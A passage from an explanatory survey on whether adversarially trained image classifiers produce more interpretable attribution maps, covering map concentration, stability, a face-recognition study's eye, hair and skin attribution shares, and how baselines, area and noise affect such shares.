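Almost every pixel has less influence in the robust network than in the standard one, and the map is concentrated because the credited pixels lost less influence than the others. Chen and colleagues added up the absolute values of the plain gradient and found that the robust network's total was 4.9% of the standard network's on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on CIFAR-100 and 1.9% on ImageNet-100. This fall isn't visible in a picture of the map, because plotting software normally stretches each map to fill the same range of colours. Integrated gradients may not fall by the same proportion,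 because completeness fixes the sum of their signed scores.

### Stability

A trivial change to an image shouldn't substantially change its map if the map is to be informative about the network. Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps' stability in two ways on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of photos from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They averaged their results over 1,000 test images per dataset that all the compared networks had labelled correctly.

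The ImageNette results deserve less weight than the others. Adversarial training there used a perturbation budget of only 1/255, cut accuracy on unaltered photos from 96.3% to 70.8%, and raised accuracy under attack from 1.6% to just 12.2%. It raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.5% to 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about ten points on both.

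To test how stable the maps were when the input changed, the researchers added random noise that left the predicted label unchanged, then compared the maps before and after using a standard measure of structural similarity between images. The standard network's maps changed fastest as the noise increased on all three datasets, and adversarial training made the maps more stable.

For output-side stability, they divided the change in the map by the change in the logits *z*, and took the worst case among nearby images *x′* with the same predicted label:

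$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here φ is the map, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower score is better, and adversarial training made the score worse. For integrated gradients, it rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST, from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.56 to 5.60 on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's explanation can fluctuate even when its output hardly changes.

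That may be true, but the formula would tend to penalise robust networks anyway. Suppose a small change to an image alters a standard network's map by 20% and its logits by 2, a ratio of 0.1. If the same change alters a robust network's map by only 5% and its logits by 0.25, the ratio is 0.2. The robust network's ratio is twice as bad even though its map changes a quarter as much, because its logits change only an eighth as much, and adversarial training is designed to keep the output stable. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, so a tiny change in a score near zero counts as a very large one, and a concentrated map has many scores near zero. The robust network's gain under noise and its loss on this ratio could therefore both come from the same steadier map.

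As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues slightly blur the activations early in the network during adversarial training. With the blur, the output-side figures for integrated gradients fell to 8.56, 4.36 and 5.57, and the maps were also more robust to noise. The Gini index stayed within 0.01 of its value for ordinary adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the blur with a local average raised the ratio to 10.18, and a local median raised it to 11.94, both worse than adversarial training with no filter.

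### Do the credited pixels matter more?

Bhusal and colleagues also removed pixels in order of their score, highest first, and filled each gap with a noisy blend of its surroundings. A larger drop in the network's output counts in the map's favour. The average drop for maps made with integrated gradients was:

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
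| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Robust networks did better on two of the three datasets. Adversarial training made even less difference to plain gradients. Their average drop went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli got more favourable results for robust networks' plain gradients, using a different test on four image benchmarks. They found that large gradients marked the pixels relevant to the task reasonably well in robust networks, but could fail badly to do so in standard ones.

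Each map in the table is tested on its own network, so a higher number can mean that the map is more accurate or that the network's predictions are easier to disrupt. If a robust network depends on fewer pixels, removing them will disrupt its predictions more, even if both maps describe their networks equally well.

### What people made of the maps

To find out whether people see the difference, Bhusal and colleagues recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps of plain gradients, not integrated gradients, for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 pictures. They saw one map from each of the three networks, without knowing which network had produced which. They rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statements that the map was enough to understand the decision and that it made them trust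 the classification.

The standard network's maps averaged 2.08 for understanding and 2.02 for trust. The adversarially trained network's maps averaged 2.99 and 3.08, and those of the network with the added blur averaged 3.33 and 3.14. Since 3 is the neutral middle of the scale, adversarial training raised the ratings from clearly poor to neutral. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the blurred network's as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard one's. They often called the standard maps too noisy. They complained that the adversarially trained network's maps were sharp but incomplete and "miss structure around the object".

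The students preferred the blurred network's maps although the plain gradients of the two robust networks were almost equally concentrated, at 0.73 and 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.67 and 0.68 on CIFAR-10. Credit on fewer pixels therefore doesn't explain why the blurred maps were easier to read. A student can also trust a tidy outline of a shoe without learning which part of the shoe decided the label. Asking students to name the feature a map showed would have tested more directly whether it was recognisable, but the study didn't do this.

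### When too few pixels decide

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, see the concentration as a defect. They found that a few features dominate the predictions of networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and that this dominance grows with the perturbation budget. They then attacked those features and called the result a vulnerability. Bhusal and colleagues use a very similar test, but they count it in a map's favour when removing its top pixels ruins the prediction. Both interpretations can be right, because a map can accurately show that a network relies on too few features.

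They used two attacks, which Chen and colleagues repeated. One adds strong random noise to the highest-scoring pixels or replaces those pixels with noise. The other covers the areas around those pixels with black, grey or white squares. Both leave changes anyone can see, and neither needs the careful search that produces an adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues used integrated gradients to place the squares in one version of the second attack. They counted errors only on pictures that every network in the comparison had labelled correctly beforehand:

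| Dataset | Network | Black | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 29.13% | 13.84% | 23.27% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarially trained | 43.49% | 14.89% | 47.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 72.51% | 48.03% | 62.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 59.02% | 37.08% | 56.51% |

On ImageNet-100, the robust network made about twice as many errors as the standard one with white squares, and nearly the same number with grey. On CIFAR-100, it did better than the standard network with every colour. Under the noise attack, the robust network's error rate on ImageNet-100 reached around 70%, well above the standard network's, but on CIFAR-100 the standard network again did worse. So the vulnerability appears where the credit is extremely concentrated, and a moderate rise in the Gini index doesn't cause it.

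Chen and colleagues explain the effect of noise by treating the class score as a weighted sum of pixels. Independent noise of variance σ² on each pixel then adds variance to the score equal to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This variance is 2σ² when two pixels each have weight 1, but 4σ² when one has weight 2 and the other 0. For the same total weight, an uneven split always makes the score vary more than an even one.

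But adversarial training shrinks the total weight about fiftyfold. On ImageNet-100, the sum of squared weights in the areas hidden by the squares was 166 for the standard network and 1.1 for the robust one. By this account, noise should move the standard network's score much further. Chen and colleagues think the standard network withstands the noise because it starts with a large lead. Its average confidence on correctly labelled pictures was 96.73%, against 77.07% for the robust network. Some of the harm that seems to come from concentrating the weight may therefore come from lower confidence.

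Two other results support this. The robust network on ImageNet-100 was also more vulnerable than the standard one when noise was added to pixels chosen at random, regardless of the map. Under the milder noise of ImageNet-C, a set of photos with common kinds of damage, the standard network was more vulnerable. At the middle of five levels of Gaussian noise, it mislabelled 66.31% of the pictures, while the robust network mislabelled 38.17%.

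### Is a handful of decisive pixels a recognisable feature?

A person who recognises a bird by its beak can still do so when a few dots on the beak are replaced with noise. A network that fails after the same change may have been relying on those dots rather than the beak. The noise attack is therefore some evidence against the claim that robust networks rely on recognisable features, at least on ImageNet-100, although the network's low confidence could also explain the failures.

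The attack with squares is less informative about this. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten squares, each up to 41 pixels wide on ImageNet-100 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Without overlap, ten 9-by-9 squares would hide 79% of a CIFAR-100 picture. A classifier that relied on beaks and wings exactly as people do would also make mistakes when white squares covered them, so errors under this attack are compatible with using recognisable features.

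The maps don't show whether the network uses features people can recognise either. The Gini index ignores the position of pixels, so 0.936 could describe a crisp outline or a scatter of dots. The regional index suggests that the credited pixels are widely spread, but the pixels of an outline would be too.

Chen and colleagues' remedy shows that a network can be robust without such extreme concentration. Their method, input gradient distillation, starts with an ordinary standard network and keeps it fixed. It then trains a second network adversarially, with an extra reward for pointing its gradient in the same direction as the standard network's on unaltered images:

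$$\text{loss} = L\left(f_{\text{robust}}(x_{\text{adv}}),\, y\right) - \lambda \cos\left(\nabla f_{\text{robust}}(x),\ \nabla f_{\text{standard}}(x)\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the adversarial image, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The cosine depends on the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, so the robust network can keep its gradients small while spreading them over more pixels.

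With λ = 4 on ImageNet-100, the Gini index for integrated gradients fell from 0.936 to 0.701. Accuracy under adversarial attack fell only from 33.28% to 31.20%, and accuracy on unaltered photos rose from 70.74% to 72.18%. Errors under the noise attack fell from around 70% to around 10%. With squares placed using integrated gradients, errors fell from 43.49% to 31.92% for black squares and from 47.93% to 33.53% for white ones, but the standard network still made fewer errors. The regional index fell only slightly, from 0.382 to 0.365.

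Chen and colleagues show plain-gradient maps in which the highlighted pixels for these networks lie mainly on parts such as a bird's wings, with fewer on the background than in a standard network's map. They describe the change as a move from "robust pixels" to "robust regions". If that impression holds up, the less concentrated of two robust networks' maps is the more recognisable, so a higher Gini index doesn't show that a network uses features people would recognise.

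The method works less well on small pictures. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the index for integrated gradients from 0.672 to 0.636. Errors with the squares changed little, rising slightly for black and falling by two or three points for grey and white. On CIFAR-10 the method also shrank the gradients, an unintended effect, and could make the network less robust to noise.

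## What did the face-recognition study find about eyes, hair and skin?

Software can automatically outline the eyes, hair and skin in a portrait, which makes it easy to check whether the credited pixels fall on features a person would name. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues did this in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023), a study of privacy. Each class in their face-recognition networks was a person. They tested whether someone who sees only a network's outputs could infer that person's hair colour, gender or racial appearance, none of which were in the training labels. This was possible, and adversarially trained networks leaked more of this information than standard ones. Struppek and colleagues used integrated gradients to help explain the difference.

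### The two networks

Both networks were ResNet-101s, which have 101 layers. They were trained on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photos, from which the study used 37,879 pictures of 530 people, about 71 each. Adversarial training used seven PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The ImageNet-100 network whose credit became so concentrated had twice that budget, so there is less reason to expect a handful of pixels to dominate here.

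The researchers trained on two versions of the photos, one cropped to the face and one uncropped. Accuracy on unaltered photos was:

| Photos | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 94.93% | 88.12% |
| Uncropped | 78.75% | 55.23% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the error rate on both versions, and the robust network got almost half of the faces wrong on uncropped photos. Some of the difference between its maps and the standard network's could therefore come from its lower accuracy. A standard network with the same accuracy, for example one trained on fewer photos, would have helped to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of adversarial training.

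### Measuring a region's share

The portraits for the maps came from another collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which contains sharp photos of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each of 100 portraits, the researchers computed integrated gradients and took the absolute value of the scores. A separate network, trained to segment faces, marked which pixels belonged to each of seven regions. The relative attribution of a region *R* in a portrait *x* is then

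$$A_R(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\mathrm{IG}_i(x)|}{\sum_{j} |\mathrm{IG}_j(x)|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute scores inside the region, and the denominator is the sum over the whole picture. The researchers compared this ratio, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the two networks.

Relative attribution measures how much a region influences the output, but not in which direction, because the formula uses absolute values. A part of the eye that counts against an identity therefore increases the eye's share, just as a part that counts in favour of that identity does.

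Dividing by the total removes the overall strength of the map. This is useful because, as Chen and colleagues found for plain gradients, a robust network's scores can be a small fraction of a standard network's. But it also limits what the shares mean. With made-up numbers, two maps of the same portrait might look like this:

| Region | Standard: score | Standard: share | Robust: score | Robust: share |
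|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 20 | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Hair | 50 | 25% | 3 | 30% |
| Skin | 80 | 40% | 3 | 30% |
| Everything else | 50 | 25% | 2.5 | 25% |

The eyes' share rises by half even though their total score falls by more than 90%. In this example, adversarial training makes every part of the face matter less to the output, but the drop is smaller for the eyes than for the skin. A region with a larger share matters more relative to the rest of the picture, but changing it wouldn't necessarily move the robust network's output further than the standard network's.

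The shares also add up to 100% over the whole picture, so when the share for the eyes and hair rises, the share for something else must fall, even if the network uses that other region just as it did before.

### More credit on eyes and hair, less on skin

The robust network put a larger share of its attribution on the eyes and hair than the standard network did, and a smaller share on general skin. General skin presumably means the cheeks, forehead and other areas left over after the segmentation marks the smaller parts of the face. Struppek and colleagues plot the shares, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their exact size.

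This fits the hypothesis if "features people can recognise" refers to the parts of the face that receive credit. If asked how they recognised a face, people would be more likely to mention the eyes or hair than a patch of cheek. A cheek also has few edges or distinct shapes, so a standard network is plausibly using faint texture there.

But skin also has visible features that people use to describe one another, such as complexion, freckles and wrinkles. A region's share of the credit doesn't show whether the network used these features or a faint pattern in the same pixels. The measurement therefore can't show that the standard network's extra credit on skin goes to non-robust features, or that the robust network's extra credit on eyes goes to robust ones.

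Hair is easy to see and can help tell two actors apart in a collection of photos, but people cut and dye it. A face recogniser that relies on blonde hair is using a perceptually meaningful feature, though perhaps also a spurious one, which will fail when the actor appears with brown hair. So more attribution to hair can support the hypothesis and still be a problem for anyone who wants to use the network.

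### The gender result

The researchers also showed the networks portraits edited to change one visible attribute, and inferred the attribute of each class from the outputs. Their inferences about gender were correct in 96.62% of cases for robust networks and 93.08% for standard ones.

FaceScrub has about as many men as women, so guessing would be right about half the time. Gender inferences from standard networks are already right about 93% of the time, and adversarial training adds only 3.5 percentage points. But this cuts the share of wrong inferences by about half, from 6.92% to 3.38%. Over 530 people, that would be about 18 mistakes instead of 37.

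Robust features may explain this result. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on robust features, which tend to be visible to people. Gender, hair colour and racial appearance are also visible, so the network's outputs should depend more closely on them, which makes them easier to infer. The region shares support the middle steps of this argument, since eyes and hair are visible parts of a face that differ between people.

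Ilyas and colleagues' experiments support the first step well. The rest is plausible, but the two sets of results don't test it together. Adversarial training changed both the maps and the success of the inferences, and with only two kinds of network to compare, we can't tell whether the two changes are related. A series of networks trained with different budgets would help show whether those that assign more credit to hair also reveal more about hair colour.

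The regions also don't match the attributes neatly. Hair can indicate gender, but so can a beard, make-up or the shape of a jaw, which all lie at least partly on skin, where the robust network's share of credit was smaller. If a smaller share meant less use of everything visible in a region, the robust network should have revealed less about complexion. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that robust networks are more vulnerable to this kind of inference. The smaller share and the general claim are compatible if the robust network takes complexion from the skin and the standard network takes both complexion and a lot of faint texture. But then the argument rests on the attribute inferences, and the region shares add little to it.

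A simpler explanation for the gender result is that accidental changes to the images affect robust networks less. Editing software usually also makes slight, unintended changes to texture, lighting and background, and standard networks are sensitive to these. Suppose that making a portrait look more feminine raises an actress's score by 1 in both networks, and that the accidental changes shift it by up to 2 in either direction in the standard network, but by only up to 0.2 in the robust one. The robust network's score would then rise every time, while the standard network's would sometimes fall. Gender would be easier to infer from the robust network even though both networks respond to it equally.

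On this account, adversarial training leaves the response to gender unchanged and reduces the response to everything else. That would still be a change towards recognisable features, because visible properties would explain more of the change in the output. It would not mean that the network had learned to use gender, or any other visible property, more than before. The percentage of correct inferences can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because it measures how often the responses are in the right direction, not how large they are.

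The gender result is still better evidence for the hypothesis than the attribution maps are. When the researchers changed something a person can see, the networks' outputs changed too, which no attribution map can establish. But the result concerns gender as a whole and gives no reason to think the eyes were responsible.

### What could change the comparison

Struppek and colleagues leave out several details needed to judge the region shares, including the baseline. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by 0.1 for dark hair at a tenth of full brightness, and by 0.8 for a pale cheek at eight tenths. With a white baseline, the multipliers are 0.9 for the hair and 0.2 for the cheek. Many programs use a baseline of zeros by default, but zero can mean black or a middling grey, depending on how the program scales the pixel values.

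Both networks receive the same portraits, so the multipliers alone can't make one network favour hair and the other skin. But they do affect which pixels count in the comparison. With a black baseline, the result for hair mostly describes people with light hair. The two networks may also respond differently to the faded images each baseline produces. Repeating the measurement with black, grey and white baselines would show whether the direction of the result depends on the baseline.

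The paper doesn't give the number of steps either. Sotoudeh and Thakur's results suggest that too few steps would cause extra numerical error for standard networks, and that error could fall largely on the skin, which covers much more of a face than the eyes do.

The spread of the results is also missing. Eyes take up more of some portraits than others, and glasses or a fringe can hide them. If the difference between the two networks' shares for the eyes had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across portraits, its average over 100 portraits would have a standard error of 0.5 points. An average difference of 3 points would then be convincing, but one of 0.5 points would not.

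The larger problem is variation between training runs, which more portraits wouldn't solve. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starts can end up with different weaknesses, as Nakkiran's adversarial examples showed, and integrated gradients may also assign credit differently for each. A hundred portraits can establish that the eyes get more credit in one robust network than in one standard network. But to attribute this to adversarial training, the difference between the two kinds of network has to be larger than the usual difference between two networks of the same kind. The two networks may also have differed in their initial parameters or length of training, either of which could affect the maps.

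The portraits also differ from the training photos. Neither network can have memorised the new portraits, which is an advantage, but most of the people on Flickr are not among the 530 celebrities, so there is usually no correct label. Each map therefore explains why a stranger's face received a certain score for some actor. If each map explains the network's own top choice, the two networks will often have chosen different actors, perhaps one with striking eyes and one with a complexion similar to the stranger's. Part of the difference between the maps would then come from explaining scores for different actors. Maps of held-out FaceScrub photos that both networks label correctly would avoid this, because both would explain the score for the same, correct person.

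Segmentation is a smaller concern, since both networks' maps can use the same outlines. But a robust network's gradients tend to follow edges, including the border between hair and skin. Moving that border by a few pixels could shift a noticeable amount of the robust network's credit from hair to skin. The shift would be smaller for the standard network if its credit is more evenly spread.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the region measurements by late 2026. The abstract of a later workshop version of the paper keeps the findings on hair colour, gender and racial appearance but leaves out the claim about robust networks, perhaps only to save space. Other research supports a link between robustness and privacy leaks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that how well training images can be reconstructed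 closely tracks robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces the success of recent privacy defences to an unintended reliance on non-robust features.

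## How should a region's share of attribution be computed and compared?

The face-recognition comparison is based on one number per region, the share of the absolute attribution that falls inside it. This share depends on the network, but also on the region's size and brightness and on several choices by the researcher.

### The same ratio under other names

Researchers who grade attribution methods already use this ratio. An early test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced an energy-based pointing game, which divides the sum of the map's values inside the box by their sum over the whole image. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) uses an object mask and absolute values, which gives the same formula as relative attribution. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations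 with CLEVR-XAI*, call the ratio relevance mass accuracy and compute it after making the maps positive.

These scores rank several methods on the same network by the share each puts on the object, with the largest share ranked best. Struppek and colleagues instead compare two networks using the same method, so a larger share can mean either that the network depends more on the region or that the method works better on that network.

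Arras and colleagues warn that the scores can mislead on photos, because a classifier may rely on the background. They therefore used computer-drawn scenes of simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The network has to use the sphere to answer that question, so the attribution should fall on it.

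They also propose relevance rank accuracy, the fraction of the map's *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a mask of *K* pixels. A few extreme pixels can dominate a region's share but not its rank accuracy, so rank accuracy is a useful second measure for robust networks with very concentrated maps.

Whether two networks appear to differ can depend on the score used. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, using 1,500 ImageNet photos. The share of integrated gradients inside the object's bounding box was 0.50 for the standard network and 0.65 for the robust one. A second score, which measures the overlap between the box and the positively scored pixels but ignores how large their scores are, was 0.34 for the standard network and 0.33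 for the robust one.

### Area

A map that scattered its credit evenly would give each region a share equal to its area. Dividing by the area therefore shows how the share compares with chance:

$$\text{area-corrected share} = \frac{\text{share of attribution}}{\text{share of the picture's pixels}}$$

Suppose that the eyes fill 2% of a portrait and get 6.5% of the attribution, while the skin fills 35% and gets 33.75%. The skin gets about five times as much attribution as the eyes. But dividing each region's share of attribution by its share of the area gives 3.25 for the eyes and 0.96 for the skin, which is slightly below the chance level of 1. Struppek and colleagues write that the standard network assigns most of its attribution to non-specific parts of the skin. Without the areas, we can't tell whether attribution is concentrated on the skin or the skin just covers a large part of the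 image.

Correcting for area doesn't change which of two networks gives a region the larger share on one portrait, because the area is the same for both. It can make a difference when averaging over portraits. If the eyes get 6% of the credit in two portraits but fill 1% of one and 3% of the other, the corrected shares are 6 and 2, which average 4. Dividing the average share by the average area gives 3. The corrected share also can't exceed one divided by the area, which is 50 for these eyes and 2.9 for the skin, so it's unsuitable for ranking regions of very different sizes.

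The area of the box or mask also affects how to read localisation scores. Wang and colleagues kept photos whose box covered up to 80% of the picture. If the boxes covered half the picture on average, the standard network's score of 0.50 would be no better than chance. *Score-CAM* excluded photos in which the object filled more than half the frame. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects of more than 1,000 pixels, which left about 6% of their pictures, the average share on the object rose from 0.71 to 0.80 for integrated gradients and from 0.49 to 0.82 for the plain gradient. They explain the rise by easier questions, but a larger mask also captures more attribution by chance.

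### Signs and colours

Suppose the eyes contain scores of +5 and −3, and the hair +3 and −1. The absolute values sum to 8 for the eyes and 4 for the hair, so the eyes get two thirds of the attribution. The signed scores sum to 2 in each region, so the shares are equal. The signed sum measures how far the region moved the output from its baseline value.

Signed contributions are awkward to turn into shares. If four regions contribute +6, +3, −4 and −1, the total is 4 and the first region's share is 150%. It is clearer to report the signed sums, in logit units, next to the absolute shares.

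For a standard network, a region's share can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed from signed or absolute attributions. In Wang and colleagues' standard network, the positive portion of the integrated gradients inside the box was 0.51, about what random signs would give, compared with 0.65 in the robust network. Taking absolute values therefore removes more cancellation in the standard network than in the robust one.

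Each pixel also has three colour scores, which must be combined into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this and found that squaring the scores suited the mass measure best. Squaring gives large scores more weight. If one pixel inside the mask scores 10 and ten pixels outside score 1 each, the region's share is 50% with absolute values and 91% with squares. Squaring would therefore give faint speckle less weight and so reduce the difference between a standard and a robust network. Struppek and colleagues use absolute values, but don't specify whether they took them before or after adding the colours. The order matters because scores with opposite signs cancel only if the colours are added first.

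### The class to explain

A face recogniser with 530 identities has 530 logits, and each logit has its own attribution map. Struppek and colleagues report shares over 100 portraits and 530 identities, so they apparently computed a map for each identity on every portrait. If so, both networks' shares are averages over the same identities, and the difference between them doesn't come from the networks predicting different identities for the same portrait.

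But averaging absolute shares over all identities shows where the network is sensitive in general, rather than what makes it recognise a particular person. A blue eye might add 4 units to one actor's logit and subtract 4 from another's, and its absolute score would be 4 both times.

Maps for different classes can look alike because, as Arras and colleagues point out, a classifier processes the picture in the same way for every class until the last layer, so it detects all the features that matter for any class. One can isolate what is specific to an actor by computing the map for the actor's logit minus the average of the other logits. Because integrated gradients is linear, this equals the actor's map minus the average of the other maps, so whatever is common to all identities cancels out.

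### Errors in the outline

A badly placed outline affects small regions most. Struppek and colleagues' networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If the eyes fill 2% of the picture, each eye is a patch of about 36 by 14 pixels. Moving the outline outwards by one pixel on every side adds 21% to the patch's area, but only about 3% to a compact area of skin that fills 35% of the picture.

Bounding boxes are even cruder. Wang and colleagues found that many missed relevant objects or were so big that they included irrelevant features. For faces, researchers could test whether the result depends on the segmentation by expanding and shrinking every outline by a few pixels and reporting the range of shares.

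### The baseline

Integrated gradients assign no attribution to pixels that match the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photo of a killer whale, where a black baseline left the black parts of the whale out of the attribution map. A baseline of another colour leaves out pixels of that colour instead.

An invented portrait shows how far this can move the shares. Suppose that every region has one uniform brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that the network's average gradient has the same size at every pixel, whatever the baseline. Each region's credit is then its area times its difference in brightness from the baseline:

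| Region | Area | Brightness | Share, black baseline | Share, mid-grey baseline | Share, white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2% | 0.3 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Dark hair | 25% | 0.1 | 5.8% | 71.9% | 39.5% |
| Skin | 35% | 0.6 | 48.7% | 25.2% | 24.6% |
| Everything else | 38% | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0% | 33.4% |

The hair's share of attribution rises from 6% to 72%, although the network is equally sensitive everywhere. A black baseline reduces the attribution of dark hair and pupils, and a grey one reduces that of mid-tones, which in many portraits include much of the skin.

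Struppek and colleagues scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so if they used the common default of zeros, their baseline was mid-grey. The comparison would then capture little of the networks' sensitivity to mid-toned skin and much of their sensitivity to very dark or very light hair. Changing the baseline could even reverse which network has the larger hair share. If the standard network were sensitive to dark strands and the robust one to highlights, a black baseline would favour the robust network and a white baseline would favour the standard one.

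Arras and colleagues measured the effect on a real network. Integrated gradients gave the object in question an average of 0.27 of the attribution with a black baseline, and 0.71 with a baseline of the dataset's average colour. That colour is a grey close to the background's, so it pushes the background's scores towards zero whatever the network does. Some of the improvement is therefore automatic. Low background scores are right for these scenes, whose background is uninformative, but a portrait's background may be informative.

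Wang and colleagues found that, in photos of dogs, a baseline of the opposite colour to the dog put more credit on the dog, while one of the same colour put more on the background. In a photo of a black dog and a white dog, labelled "Labrador retriever", which dog got more credit depended on whether the baseline was black or white.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a single colour:

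| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image furthest from the original | Still contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | Favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly differ from their blurred version |
| Random pixel values | Some values match the image by chance, so the map needs averaging over many baselines |
| The original with random noise added | Also needs averaging, and depends on the amount of noise |
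| Many training images, averaged | Needs more computation for an accurate result |

A blurred copy of the image would be a poor baseline for comparing skin with eyes, because it lowers the attribution of smooth cheeks but not of lashes. Averaging over baselines drawn from training images avoids consistently overlooking any one colour, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

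Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photos and measuring how fast the correct class's logit fell. Training images and random pixel values did better than most of the other baselines, but the researchers did not name a best one. The blurred baseline also did well when they replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the replacement pixels.

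Wang and colleagues use the nearest adversarial example they can find as the baseline, so the path covers only the short distance from that example to the image. This raised the share of attribution inside the object's box from 0.50 to 0.54 for the standard network and from 0.65 to 0.74 for the robust one, widening the gap from 15 to 20 percentage points. However, the two networks have different adversarial examples and therefore different baselines, which may account for some of the gap.

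### How less noise can look like a change of features

A standard network's map usually has more speckle than a robust network's. Suppose that some of it is noise, meaning scores that don't reflect what the output depends on, and that it's spread evenly over the picture. This alone could produce the pattern in the face-recognition study. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The real attribution adds up to 100 units, and the noise to 300:

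| Region | Area | Real attribution | Noise | Share with noise | Share without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2% | 20 | 6 | 6.5% | 20% |
| Hair | 25% | 30 | 75 | 26.25% | 30% |
| Skin | 35% | 30 | 105 | 33.75% | 30% |
| Everything else | 38% | 20 | 114 | 33.5% | 20% |

If adversarial training only removed the noise, the shares of the eyes and hair would rise and the skin's would fall, even though both networks used the same features to the same extent. Struppek and colleagues found these same changes.

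The general rule is that noise pulls each region's share towards its area. With *R* units of real attribution and *N* units of noise,

$$\text{measured share} = \frac{R}{R+N} \cdot \text{real share} + \frac{N}{R+N} \cdot \text{area}$$

For the eyes, this is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 2%, or 6.5%. Removing the noise raises the share of any region whose real share exceeds its area and lowers the others. Correcting for area doesn't solve the problem, because the noise pulls every corrected share towards 1. It reduces the eyes' corrected share from 10 to 3.25.

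The example simplifies by assuming that the size of the noise adds to the size of the real score. A real score of +3 becomes +4 with noise of +1 and +2 with noise of −1. The average size is still 3, so the noise adds nothing on average. Where the noise is larger than the real score, the average size equals the size of the noise. If the real attribution and the noise are each spread evenly within every region, and the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the four noisy shares become 6.4%, 23.9%, 33.4% and 36.3%. Removing the noise still raises the shares of the eyes and hair and lowers the share of the skin.

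### Controls

Comparing signed sums is the easiest check, since it needs only the maps that researchers have already computed. If a region has 1,000 pixels with noise of size 1 and independent random signs, the noise adds 1,000 to the absolute sum but typically changes the signed sum by only about 32, the square root of 1,000. If each region contributes the same proportion of the signed total in both networks, the difference in absolute shares is probably noise. If the skin still contributes a much larger proportion of the signed total in the standard network, that network is probably using something there. A signed sum near zero is harder to interpret, because real contributions can also cancel.

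Smoothing the maps is another check. Wang and colleagues averaged the plain gradient over many noisy copies of each photo. This raised the share inside the box from 0.47 to 0.55 for the standard network, but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for the robust one. The gap shrank from 13 points to 7 although nobody had retrained either network, so about half of it depended on how the researchers computed the map. But the noise can also hide faint patterns that the standard network uses. Averaging the signed scores of neighbouring pixels in the finished map avoids this problem, because the network still receives the original photo.

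An untrained network with the same design shows how much of a region's share of attribution comes from the picture and the method. If the eyes' share is three times their share of the area in that network too, the contrast between pupil and white may be enough to produce the result. The control should use the same baseline, since *GANMEX*, a paper on attribution baselines, links single-colour baselines to maps that barely change when the network's weights are randomised. But a map that matches an untrained network's can still be right. Sturmfels and colleagues added noise to pictures of digits, and the brightness of the noise revealed the label. A network with over 99% accuracy on this task had the same kind of map as an untrained one.

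An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Eyes and hair have many edges and cheeks have few, so its map may well favour the eyes and hair too. If the robust network's shares are no higher than the edge detector's, they may show only that the network's gradients follow outlines. Sturmfels and colleagues give an example of how a map of outlines can mislead. They added a patch to the top left corner of each digit picture, with a brightness that revealed the label. The edge detector traced the digit neatly, as a person would expect of a good explanation, but the network relied heavily on the patch, which they confirmed by removing it.

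A change of features better explains the difference between the networks if it remains with signed sums and smoothed maps, and is larger than the untrained network and the edge detector can account for.

### Partly forged faces

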